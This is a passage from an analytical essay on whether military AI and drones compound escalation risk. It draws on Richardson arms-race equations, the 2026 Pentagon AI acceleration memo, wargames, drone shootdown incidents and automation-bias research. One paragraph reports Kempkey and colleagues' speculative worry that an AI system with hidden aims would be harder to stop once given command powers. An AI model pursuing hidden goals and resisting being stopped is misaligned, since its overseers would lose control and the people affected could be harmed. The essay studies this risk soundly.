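The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The reaction terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's level, and the restraint terms *a* and *b* measure how strongly its own level holds it back. Richardson had expense and fatigue in mind as restraints; with AI, restraint could also come from fear of accidents or from lawyers who object. The terms *g* and *h* cover whatever raises a side's level regardless of its rival, such as old grievances, ambition or pressure from industry.

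Richardson's *b* is a restraint term, not the feedback strength *b* in the earlier model of a single military. The earlier *a* is closest to his *g*, not his *a*.

Suppose *x* rises by 1 and stays there. The second side raises *y* until its own restraint balances the new pressure, which happens when *y* has risen by *l/b*. The first side responds to each unit of that rise by raising *x* by *k/a*. One trip around the loop therefore turns an increase of 1 into an increase of *kl/ab*, a ratio that plays the same role for two states as feedback strength does for one. If *ab* exceeds *kl*, each trip adds less than the one before and the race settles. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, each trip adds more and the race runs away.

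When the race settles, both rates of change are zero, which gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Suppose the two sides are identical, with *g* and *h* at 0.1 and both restraint terms at 0.5. If both reaction terms are 0.4, then *ab* is 0.25 and *kl* is 0.16, and each side's level settles at 1. If both reaction terms are 0.6, *kl* is 0.36 and the levels grow without limit. The table shows each side's level over time when both start from zero.

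| Reaction (k and l) | Time 5 | Time 10 | Time 20 | Time 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | settles at 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 | settles at 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 147 | no limit |

With a reaction of 0.4 and restraint of 0.5, each side aims for four-fifths of its rival's level of risk plus a small fixed amount. Both can meet their targets, so the race settles, but each side ends up accepting five times the risk it would have accepted alone. If the reaction is 0.6 instead, each side aims for a level at least a fifth above the other's, and they cannot both achieve that.

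The condition depends on the product of the two reactions, so the race can settle even when one side reacts strongly, provided the other reacts weakly enough. If the first side reacts at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, *kl* is 0.18, which is below 0.25, and the race settles with the first side at 2 and the second at 1.

Richardson did not think such races were inevitable. He said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. He applied them to the defence budgets of the European alliances before 1914, where he could add up the spending. No government publishes a figure for the risk it accepts in delegating to AI, so the numbers here can show what must be true for the argument to hold, but not whether it does hold.

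### Haste in fielding

Rivalry could lead a state to put AI into service before anyone knows how well it works. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) trace this haste to uncertainty about how much AI-powered weapons would matter in a major war. A policymaker who fears investing too little may prefer to overestimate them, and rivals may then match each other's investments. The uncertainty also gives militaries a reason to look for a conflict in which to test their systems, because peacetime trials can't fully show how well they work. For example, a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe might fail in the tropics, and its users might not find out until they fought there.

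A state responds to the level it believes its rival has reached, even if that belief is wrong. If both sides overestimate each other by 50%, a reaction of 0.4 has the same effect as one of 0.6, and a race that would have settled keeps escalating. Secrecy alone could therefore cause runaway escalation, even if neither side reacts more strongly to a known threat.

Autonomous weapons might also weaken restraint. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines reduces a country's casualties, which makes starting a war less politically damaging. They expect well-matched rivals to have more low-level clashes, any of which could spread. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons harm no more civilians than soldiers would, though they think this is optimistic.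 The danger they describe therefore doesn't depend on faulty software, and it grows as the weapons improve.

In Richardson's equations, this lowers *a* and *b*. With reactions at 0.4, a fall in restraint from 0.5 to 0.45 doubles the level at which each side settles, from 1 to 2. If restraint falls to 0.4, the race never settles. Less serious losses raised the risk a single military accepted only once, but between rivals the same change could start a continuing rise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues don't estimate how much casualties restrain leaders today, so the size of the effect is unknown.

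The clearest official statement in favour of haste comes from the United States. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI acceleration strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, the secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells senior leaders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He asks them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

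Hegseth's orders put this into practice. He wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the possible "blockers" to fielding, and sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". Seven leading projects must each report how fast they deploy, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

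The memorandum is good evidence that a government will knowingly accept more risk from its software because it believes it is in a race. It doesn't show that the government is accepting more risk in its missions, because the strategy covers GenAI.mil's office chatbots as well as AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

It is weaker evidence of a loop between states. Hegseth writes of adversaries and an "AI arms race", but in the unclassified text he names no rival country and gives no rival's decision as the reason for an order. He attributes the pace of the race to American commercial innovation. His department says in its announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, that it wants to be the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". A state that wants to lead regardless of what others do has a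 high *g* but not necessarily a high *k*. Evidence of a loop would have to show, for example, that Chinese officials relaxed a test because of American haste and that American officials then relaxed another in response.

A state that is at war, or expects to be, may also give its AI systems more power. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that a threatened state places more value on speed, scale and autonomy. It might therefore give a system access to sensitive military data, let it issue commands, or allow it to act without a person's approval. They worry most that a system with hidden aims of its own would be harder to stop once it had these powers. They think the pressure to grant them would be greatest in fragile states during long wars, where trained officials are scarce and software can fill their posts.

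They describe this as part of their most speculative hypothesis, and say researchers still need to test whether conflict strengthens the sense of threat and whether that sense of threat leads to riskier powers for AI. They also give three reasons the hypothesis might fail. A commander whose survival depends on a system may insist that it be predictable. Safer systems may turn out to perform nearly as well, in which case haste would bring no advantage. A military could also give its software more information while keeping a person's power to overrule it.

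The hypothesis covers only half of a loop, since a rival would also have to notice the new capabilities and respond. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI, which they consider close to certain. They note that software called Avengers flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in Ukraine, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange lessons from the battlefield. They treat it as an open question whether this makes war between great powers more likely. Arms races have gone together with war mainly where the states were already rivals, as the United States and China are.

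### Speed in a crisis

A race to field AI would take years, which gives governments some time to reconsider. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, describes a much faster danger, a "flash war" in which automated systems on opposing sides react to each other so quickly that fighting starts or spreads before people can intervene. Suppose a patrol drone classifies a rival's sudden turn as an attack and fires. The rival's shore battery returns fire under its own rules, and software on nearby ships treats the battery as a new threat. Every system could be working as its designers intended, but none had been tested against the other side's systems.

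The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US regulators found that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which pushed up the volume, so the program sold faster. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%. It regained most of the sudden fall within about 20 minutes.

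The recovery began after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. The pause gave traders a moment to reassess, and the price steadied when trading resumed. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses in the trading of individual shares.

An exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it, so it can stop them all at once and reverse some of the damage afterwards. Governments can set up hotlines and agree on rules, but in a crisis no one can halt both sides' weapons or undo the sinking of a ship. A government that orders only its own systems to hold fire may fear that the other side will use the pause to strike. Scharre himself notes this difference between markets and war, and because of it a flash war could go further than the crash did.

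In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger, and no war is known to have begun in this way. Traders connect their programs to a shared market, where each sale changes the price for all the others within a fraction of a second, but militaries don't connect their weapons to a rival's. Ships take hours to move, missiles run out, and a navy can let software fire in self-defence while requiring an officer's approval for anything more. The closest military equivalents of the trading programs are cyber operations and missile defences, where a slow reply may be useless.

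Richardson's equations help to show when speed is dangerous. If automation doubles every term, including restraint, two sides that would have settled at a level of 1 still do so, in half the time. But if it doubles their reactions to each other from 0.4 to 0.8 while restraint stays at 0.5, because officers and lawyers still need time to think, both sides' levels keep rising. Speed also affects how much time there is to correct the problem. With reactions at 0.6 and restraint still at 0.5, each side's level passes 10 after about 24 units of time, which is two years if the unit is a month and less than half a minute if it is a second.

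The Cold War offers some support for the idea that restraint takes time. Kempkey and colleagues recount that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. Dozens of Cold War proxy wars never led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to decision times measured in hours and communication channels that the two sides had built over decades. The record also shows that many machine errors need not lead to war if people have the time and authority to check them.

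### What players did when they knew a rival's AI

Most of this case rests on reasoning and analogy, but *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, describes a test with human players. In crisis games held in early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security advised Green State, a fictional nuclear power. Green's ally, Orange State, was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, Green's nuclear rival.

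The organisers assigned the players at random to two groups. Both received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims. The groups differed only in that one knew how extensively Purple used AI in its national security system. Neither group knew that the organisers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The options covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure, and were ranked by severity from 1 to 6. In the second round, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. In the third, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes on both countries, hit Green's early-warning radars and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, the players chose a military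 response, picked which part of Purple's military network to target and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between the groups. They chose similar mixes of responses in the first round, with similar average severity, and did not differ significantly in their choices of target or ratings of nuclear risk. CSIS takes this as evidence against the claim that AI sets off a security dilemma, since players in both groups looked for a way out through diplomacy and better intelligence.

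The groups did differ in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes that left room for a settlement. Those who did not know chose a more aggressive but non-nuclear response. They argued that a strong blow would stop the crisis from getting worse and make up for what they did not know. There had been a hint of this difference in the first round, although the averages were similar. Players who knew about the AI chose the mildest option ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who did not know chose mid-level options 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the informed group, partly to probe what Purple could do.

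This result fits the argument that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes states react more strongly, but it is weak evidence for it. CSIS reports about six main comparisons. If none of the differences were real, six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive player could have influenced many of the choices. Because of these discussions and because there were only 29 players, the null results are also weak evidence that knowledge makes no difference.

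The games' design also limits what they can show about a loop. Both groups faced a rival that had AI, so comparing them gives little evidence of whether AI makes crises more dangerous than they would be without it. Purple's moves were fixed, so the games give a little evidence about how Green reacts to Purple (Richardson's *k*) but none about how Purple reacts to Green (*l*). They also measured how strongly players retaliated, not how much they were willing to delegate to their own AI. CSIS calls for more players, more non-Americans and further groups facing different levels of AI, including none.

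### Doubts about the race

Scharre, who warned of flash wars, rejects the phrase "arms race" for the competition over AI. According to Kempkey and colleagues' summary of his *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that rivals can count and match, and that military spending on it fell far short of the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race. He thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma.

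Scharre's first point implies that the two sides cannot observe *x* and *y* in each other and respond in proportion. His second is that their reactions, judging by spending, are too weak to overcome restraint. Both points count against a race in budgets or numbers of weapons, though the spending figures are now five years old. They are weaker evidence against a race to accept more risk, because a military can skip a test or drop an approval without spending anything, which would be hard to see in a defence budget. In the same article, Scharre also warned that belief in an arms race could itself lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

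In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen question whether a state has to react to a rival's progress in AI at all. They argue that the United States is secure because of its favourable position and its nuclear deterrent, so a rival's progress should matter only if the gap grows large enough to threaten that security. They do not regard China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat, and would have Washington concentrate on its economy and avoid military commitments abroad.

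On this view, *k* need not be above zero. If one side stops reacting, *kl* is zero and the race settles however strongly the other side reacts. With *k* at 0, *l* at 0.6 and the other terms as before, the United States would settle at 0.2 and its rival at 0.44. The rival would accept more than twice as much risk as the United States, but neither side's level would keep rising. A deterrence theorist would reply that a rival might exploit a government that doesn't react. Whether it could do so depends on how safe nuclear deterrence is from AI. If underwater drones could find missile submarines, as Panter feared, even a government that followed Lonergan and Jensen's advice would have reason to react.

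Lonergan and Jensen are also recommending a policy, not describing the current one. They observe that American military operations seem to be increasing, and the Pentagon takes the opposite view of the race in its acceleration strategy, published the same month. Ignoring China would not necessarily make the United States more cautious about AI, either. Lonergan and Jensen favour lighter regulation of technology companies at home and see promise in replacing soldiers with drones, and such policies could raise *g* and lower *a*. If the United States did not react to a rival at all (*k* = 0), the risk it accepts would settle at *g/a*. Doubling *g* to 0.2 and lowering *a* to 0.4 would then raise that risk from 0.2 to 0.5.

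## The case that AI restrains force, or raises risk only once

Losing only a machine can keep a crisis small, because the government has no deaths to avenge, though Panter and CNA warn that risking only machines may also tempt commanders into bolder missions. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

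People who expect AI and uncrewed systems to lower risk cite cases like these. They also argue that better identification prevents mistaken strikes and that a machine does not have to shoot first to protect itself. Other sceptics of compounding think that commanders set the level of risk and AI only carries out their decisions, so risk rises when a commander loosens the rules and falls when someone tightens them again.

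### Less reason to retaliate

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls the mild response to a lost drone "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that it occurs because leaders who have lost little see less need to cripple the rival's forces and feel less of the anger that makes people take risks to hit back.

He tested the idea in wargames in the autumn of 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the territory of a US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes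 to recommend a response.

All three teams that lost a crew proposed a military strike, but none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. One team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". Three of the four still worried that a weak response would make the United States look irresolute. The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit the damage. One chose to strike a single missile site, and another picked hangars where few people would die.

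Suppose three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whatever they had lost. The chance that random assignment would put those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all teams that lose a drone would propose a strike, a group of four would propose none about 6% of the time.

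Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. Officers who read about a drone chose milder responses, on average, than those who read about a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued, so a death alone does not explain the difference.

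Participants in both experiments advised as American soldiers or officials would, and elected leaders may respond more to public anger. Katunia never responded to the teams' moves, so the games measured a single act of retaliation rather than an exchange. A person flies a Predator by remote control, so the results concern the absence of a crew on board and provide little evidence about AI. According to Dizikes (2025), in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question. He also expects repeated losses to weaken restraint, sooner in states with few drones to spare.

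### Three drones lost to rivals

In December 2016, a small boat from a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider. The US survey ship that had launched the glider was then trying to retrieve it, about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines (Cronk, *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*). The United States protested through diplomatic and military channels. China returned the glider four days after taking it (DoD News, *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, 2016).

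The outcome fits Lin-Greenberg's argument, but this was an easy test because the glider collected ocean data and its loss did little harm. Rivals also often avoid force when a crew is involved. After the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American spy pilot Gary Powers in 1960, the two governments cancelled a summit but did not fight. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would probably have gone ahead if the aircraft had been a drone. If so, a drone would have saved the summit but not prevented a war, because none followed the shootdown.

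A harder test came in June 2019, when Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy Global Hawk drone. U.S. Central Command's *Iranians shoot down U.S. drone* (2019) called it an unprovoked attack in international airspace, while Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike. An official quoted by the United States Institute of Peace said planes were in the air when the order came to stand down. Trump said he stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that 150 people would die. In remarks that Fortune (2019) reproduced, he said he did not think those deaths were proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He had already said that a crew aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

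Trump's reasoning closely matches Lin-Greenberg's prediction. Yet the strike came far closer to happening than anything the drone teams proposed in the wargames, and a president who had not asked about deaths might have let it go ahead. The Forge treats the episode as an escalation because Iran attacked American forces and the United States responded in a new domain.

Iran reportedly said it had chosen not to shoot down a US Navy plane carrying 35 people near the drone, according to WOAI's *Trump confirms he called off Iran airstrikes 10 minutes before launches* (2019). If that is true, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to fire and the United States less willing to retaliate.

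The third incident took place over the Black Sea in March 2023. U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) says two Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone before one struck its propeller, forcing US operators to bring it down in the sea. Overt Defense's *Russian Su-27 Collides with US MQ-9 Reaper* (2023) reports that Russia denied any collision and that its ambassador called the drone's flight deliberate and provocative. The United States condemned the pilots and said it would keep flying.

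Again the drone's owner did not retaliate with force. But the American general in charge said that both aircraft had nearly crashed. Using a drone did not protect the Russian crew, and a Russian pilot's death would have given Moscow its own grievance. European Command also described the collision as part of a pattern of dangerous flying around US and allied aircraft, so the drone's lack of a crew may not have made the pilots bolder.

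In all three cases, the United States lost a drone and stopped short of a military strike. But it has many drones, and a poorer state might react differently. The published record probably leaves out many quieter losses, since a government can hide a missing drone more easily than a missing pilot. This would make drone incidents look more dangerous than they are.

A fourth case shows a limit of this kind of restraint. In 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then escalated by striking the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel then hit Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Iran's willingness to accept the loss of a drone did not prevent escalation, because Israel saw the flight as an attack. Israel's later strikes, however, followed the loss of a crewed jet, which fits Lin-Greenberg's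 contrast between people and machines.

### Better identification

Civilians die in military operations mainly because they are near a valid target when a force attacks it, or because the force mistakes them for the enemy. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

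The figure may come from the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, a classified review for General David Petraeus and other US commanders. Just Security's page *Larry Lewis* lists the CNA researcher as the study's lead analyst and co-author. Outsiders can't check how a classified study sorted its cases, so "about half" is an estimate from people who had access to the records, and no one else has confirmed it.

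If it is roughly right, software that recognises people and objects more reliably could save many lives. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a CNA report, looked for such opportunities in thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly troops. A program that compared the pilot's aim point with the known positions of friendly forces might have caught the error.

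However, the benefit is limited to harm from mistaken identity. Suppose a force causes 100 civilian casualties a year, 50 of them through misidentification. If software prevents a third of those 50, the total falls to about 83. If the force then carries out 20% more strikes because it trusts its targeting, the total returns to 100.

Experience with drones suggests that a better view may not lead to better decisions. Drone crews can watch a target for hours without being in danger. Yet according to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Lewis found that drone engagements in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as those by crewed aircraft. The blog emptywheel reports that he used classified strike records from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Drones may have flown different kinds of mission, so the figure alone doesn't show that they caused the difference. Duck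 of Minerva points to their narrow field of view but gives more weight to how forces use a weapon.

In August 2021, a US drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, days after an attack had killed 13 Americans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties* reports that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing belief, was among the explanations for the error. Sharper images do little to correct this bias. Software might help if it assessed the scene independently, but not if analysts had already labeled the car as a bomber's.

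There is little direct evidence on whether autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes. In the interview *Jason Matheny* (2024), the head of the RAND Corporation called the research on error rates mixed. Some analyses found fewer misses and probably fewer civilian casualties, partly because soldiers under stress and in danger sometimes make bad decisions.

### No need to shoot first

Danger affects a soldier's decision even when the soldier sees clearly. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint with four soldiers and may be carrying a bomb. If they wait and it is, all four die. If they fire and it isn't, they kill four civilians. Let *p* be the chance of a bomb, *L* the loss if the soldiers wait wrongly and *C* the harm if they fire wrongly. Firing does less expected harm when:

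p > C / (L + C)

With *L* and *C* both at 4, the soldiers fire once they think a bomb is more likely than not. If a robot replaces them, and the commander treats its loss as one-twentieth as serious as the loss of the four soldiers, *L* falls to 0.2 and firing makes sense only when the chance of a bomb is above 95%. The robot can let the car come closer before firing, and most innocent drivers will survive because it waits.

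This argument applies only to machines that are protecting themselves. In one of CNA's Afghan examples, a helicopter crew fired on a convoy carrying women and children because they expected an attack. If the crew feared for troops on the ground, using a robot helicopter would not have removed the reason to fire. Missile defences also have to act early, because they protect people or ships.

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, makes a broader case for autonomy in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). He notes that fatigue, anger and prejudice have often led people to kill. A modern sea mine is at least designed to distinguish combatants from others, whereas an old one blows up whatever touches it. But Hammes also expects battles with thousands of drones, in which militaries will no longer have time to debate each target. Even if a machine is able to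 wait before firing, it will do so only if its commander gives up some speed.

### More incidents, each less dangerous

Making each incident safer lowers total risk only if the number of incidents doesn't grow too much. The expected harm from escalation is:

expected harm = incidents × chance that each escalates × harm if it does

Suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year between crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of escalating. They can expect 0.2 escalations a year, or one every five years. They switch to drones, which halves the chance to 1% but triples the number of incidents to 30. They can now expect 0.3 escalations a year, 1.5 times as many as before, even though each incident is less likely to escalate. For the total to fall, the chance per incident would have to drop below a third of its old level.

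The third term, the harm from each clash that escalates, can change the answer. If that harm also halves, the total comes to 0.75 of the original. Lin-Greenberg's view depends on this kind of trade-off. In a talk described by Vercesi (2026), in *The Remote Revolution*, he weighed the calming effect of drones against a moral hazard effect that makes conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. He doesn't claim that the total has fallen, and nobody has measured all three terms.

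There is some reason to expect both sides to cause more incidents. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that armed drones can make force look less risky to the state that uses them. The rival also has less reason to hold back. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted the jets without trying to shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg reports from another wargame that leaders may be more willing to shoot at drones when they expect no retaliation.

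So far risk has accumulated, with more incidents but less risk in each. It would compound if each mild response encouraged a bolder attack. In *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War*, the US naval officer Evan Karlik feared that China would read the "meek retort" to the glider's seizure as permission to take more valuable craft. The incidents of 2016, 2019 and 2023 can't test this, because a different country was responsible for each. A better test would be to follow one pair of rivals for years and see whether attacks grew bolder after mild responses.

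A lower chance of escalation per incident therefore does not establish lower total risk. The argument for restraint also applies only to attacks on drones, because attacks by drones can still kill the crew of the ship they hit. Ukraine's MAGURA V5 drone boats have destroyed eight Russian warships and damaged six, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Swarm at Sea*.

### Commanders set the level

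Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it within hours, though the available technology had not changed. Some sceptics take cases like this as evidence that people, not technology, decide how much risk to accept. Lin-Greenberg, whose work also supports the case for restraint, calls technology "an instrument of policy" and argues that its effect depends on how leaders use it.

On this view, AI may still increase risk. A commander who receives a better targeting system might raise the limit on expected civilian deaths from one per strike to three, because the system finds targets that the old limit ruled out. But the limit stays at three until somebody changes it. In the model of a single military, raising the limit changes *a*, while *b* is close to zero. A successor who thinks three is too many can restore the old limit and keep the software.

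American policy on military AI has changed through written decisions by identifiable officials, which a later secretary could reverse. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 required autonomous weapons to be designed so that people could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over force, and it set up an approval process that Hammes criticised as slow. Three years later, Hegseth told officials in his acceleration strategy to remove barriers to fielding AI. Neither document shows how much risk commanders accepted on their missions.

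The war in Afghanistan offers better evidence of a reversal, although AI played no part in it. Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* quotes Lewis's account of the "unacceptable number" of civilian casualties that US forces caused between 2006 and 2009. After each incident, the military investigated, changed its guidance and promised it wouldn't happen again, but the incidents continued. The cycle ended only when leaders approved the Joint Civilian Casualty Study, whose analysts came from outside the chain of command.

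Lewis's account shows that leaders can break a harmful pattern without giving up their weapons, but also that new guidance failed to do so for several years. So even if policy sets the level of risk, orders change that level only when troops follow them.

### Telling a policy change from a loop

If policy sets the level of accepted risk, that level should change in steps that coincide with new orders, commanders or wars. It should stay flat between them, even as the force gains experience with AI, and fall promptly when leaders tighten the rules. A feedback loop should produce further increases while the rules stay the same.

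Suppose a looser rule would eventually double accepted risk from 1 to 2, and the military repeals the rule after round 20. If policy alone sets the level, *b* is 0, and *a* rises from 1 to 2, then returns to 1 after the repeal. In a loop with *b* at 0.9, *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, then returns to 0.1.

| Round | Rule in force | Policy alone (b = 0) | Loop (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | 1 | 1 |
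| 1 | looser | 2 | 1.10 |
| 5 | looser | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | looser | 2 | 1.65 |
| 20 | looser | 2 | 1.88 |
| 21 | original | 1 | 1.79 |
| 30 | original | 1 | 1.31 |

Risk falls in both columns after the repeal, so a reversal alone doesn't rule out compounding. Under policy alone, risk returns to 1 at once, while in the loop about 35% of the increase remains ten rounds later. If *b* were 1.1, risk would keep rising after the repeal until someone broke the link between one approval and the next. A change caused by policy alone can also look gradual for a few weeks while units learn the new rule.

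The timing of orders can also mislead because a headquarters sometimes writes down what its units already do. If officers have been approving strikes on a system's recommendation alone for months, an order that permits this will look like the cause of the change, even though the change came first. Investigators would need to know how strikes were approved both before and after the order.

Success with AI may itself lead a commander to change the policy, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Suppose a general raises the limit on expected civilian deaths from one to two because a month of AI-assisted strikes went well, then to three after another good month. Each increase is a separate signed order, as the policy view predicts, but each also follows from the last, as in a loop. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing why the general raised the limit. A new war or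 a change of government would support the policy view, while success at the previous limit would support the loop. The same question applies to the rise and fall of US drone strikes and to the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli targeting system.

Commanders also have to judge the information AI gives them. If officers approve whatever the software recommends, as the army's artillery targeter came to do, a written limit on civilian deaths restrains them only to the extent that the software estimates those deaths accurately.

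## Whether people accept riskier choices on an AI's advice

Officers who approve whatever the software recommends show automation bias. Psychologists have also studied the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's output when it is good enough to follow.

Neither error is the same as accepting more risk. An officer who trusts an overcautious system too much will turn down safe strikes. Over-reliance raises accepted risk only if the advice is riskier than what the officer would have chosen alone, or if the officer approves missions with more at stake because they trust the system. Experiments have mostly measured whether people follow wrong advice, which is easier to test than how much harm they will knowingly approve.

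### Errors of omission and commission

In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, even when other evidence contradicts it. A drone operator might fire because the software labels a camera as a rifle, even though the video shows a camera. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The same operator might overlook a child at the edge of the picture because the software put no box around her.

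In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe two reasons people defer to software. Hard decisions take effort, so a ready-made answer is attractive. Following a machine also lets people share the blame if something goes wrong, which some researchers call moral buffering.

Omissions are harder to catch afterwards, because there is no bad recommendation on file. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that a list of AI-generated targets can crowd out other options, so that the reviewer barely considers a different target or a decision not to strike. An officer could check every item on the list carefully and never think about what was missing. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear that the problem gets worse when everyone uses the same models, because fewer people have a different view of the situation.

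### Why better software may get less checking

People can make more of these errors when the software is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found across research on automation bias that people made significantly more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low. The likely reason is that people who see a machine fail now and then keep checking it. The review's finding compares consistent accuracy with varying accuracy, so it doesn't show that every gain in accuracy makes people careless.

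To see how this could create a feedback loop, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month. The figures below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Situation | Errors by the AI | Share that staff catch | Errors that get through | Harm per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 100 | 80% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Better AI, same checks | 20 | 80% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
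| Better AI, fewer checks | 20 | 20% | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| The same, on riskier missions | 20 | 20% | 16 | 3 | 48 |

The better software would have cut total harm from 20 to 4 if staff had kept checking as much as before. Because they check less, most of that gain is lost, though harm stays slightly below 20. It rises above 20 only in the last row, when commanders use the system in situations where each error does more harm.

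Less checking also makes the software look better than it is. If it makes 20 errors a month, staff who catch 80% of them see 16. Once they catch only 20%, they see four, and may decide that the system has improved and check even less. But no more than 20 errors a month can get through, even if nobody checks anything. For harm to keep growing, commanders must also take on riskier missions after each apparently clean record, as in normalization of deviance.

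Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that when machines prove right about tactical tasks, people give more weight to the machines' advice on other matters. This would be a serious mistake if a system that was good at recognising tanks had no comparable skill at judging how a rival would respond to a strike. This spread of trust could be one link in the feedback loop, but Elbaum and Panter have not measured it.

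### A little knowledge of AI

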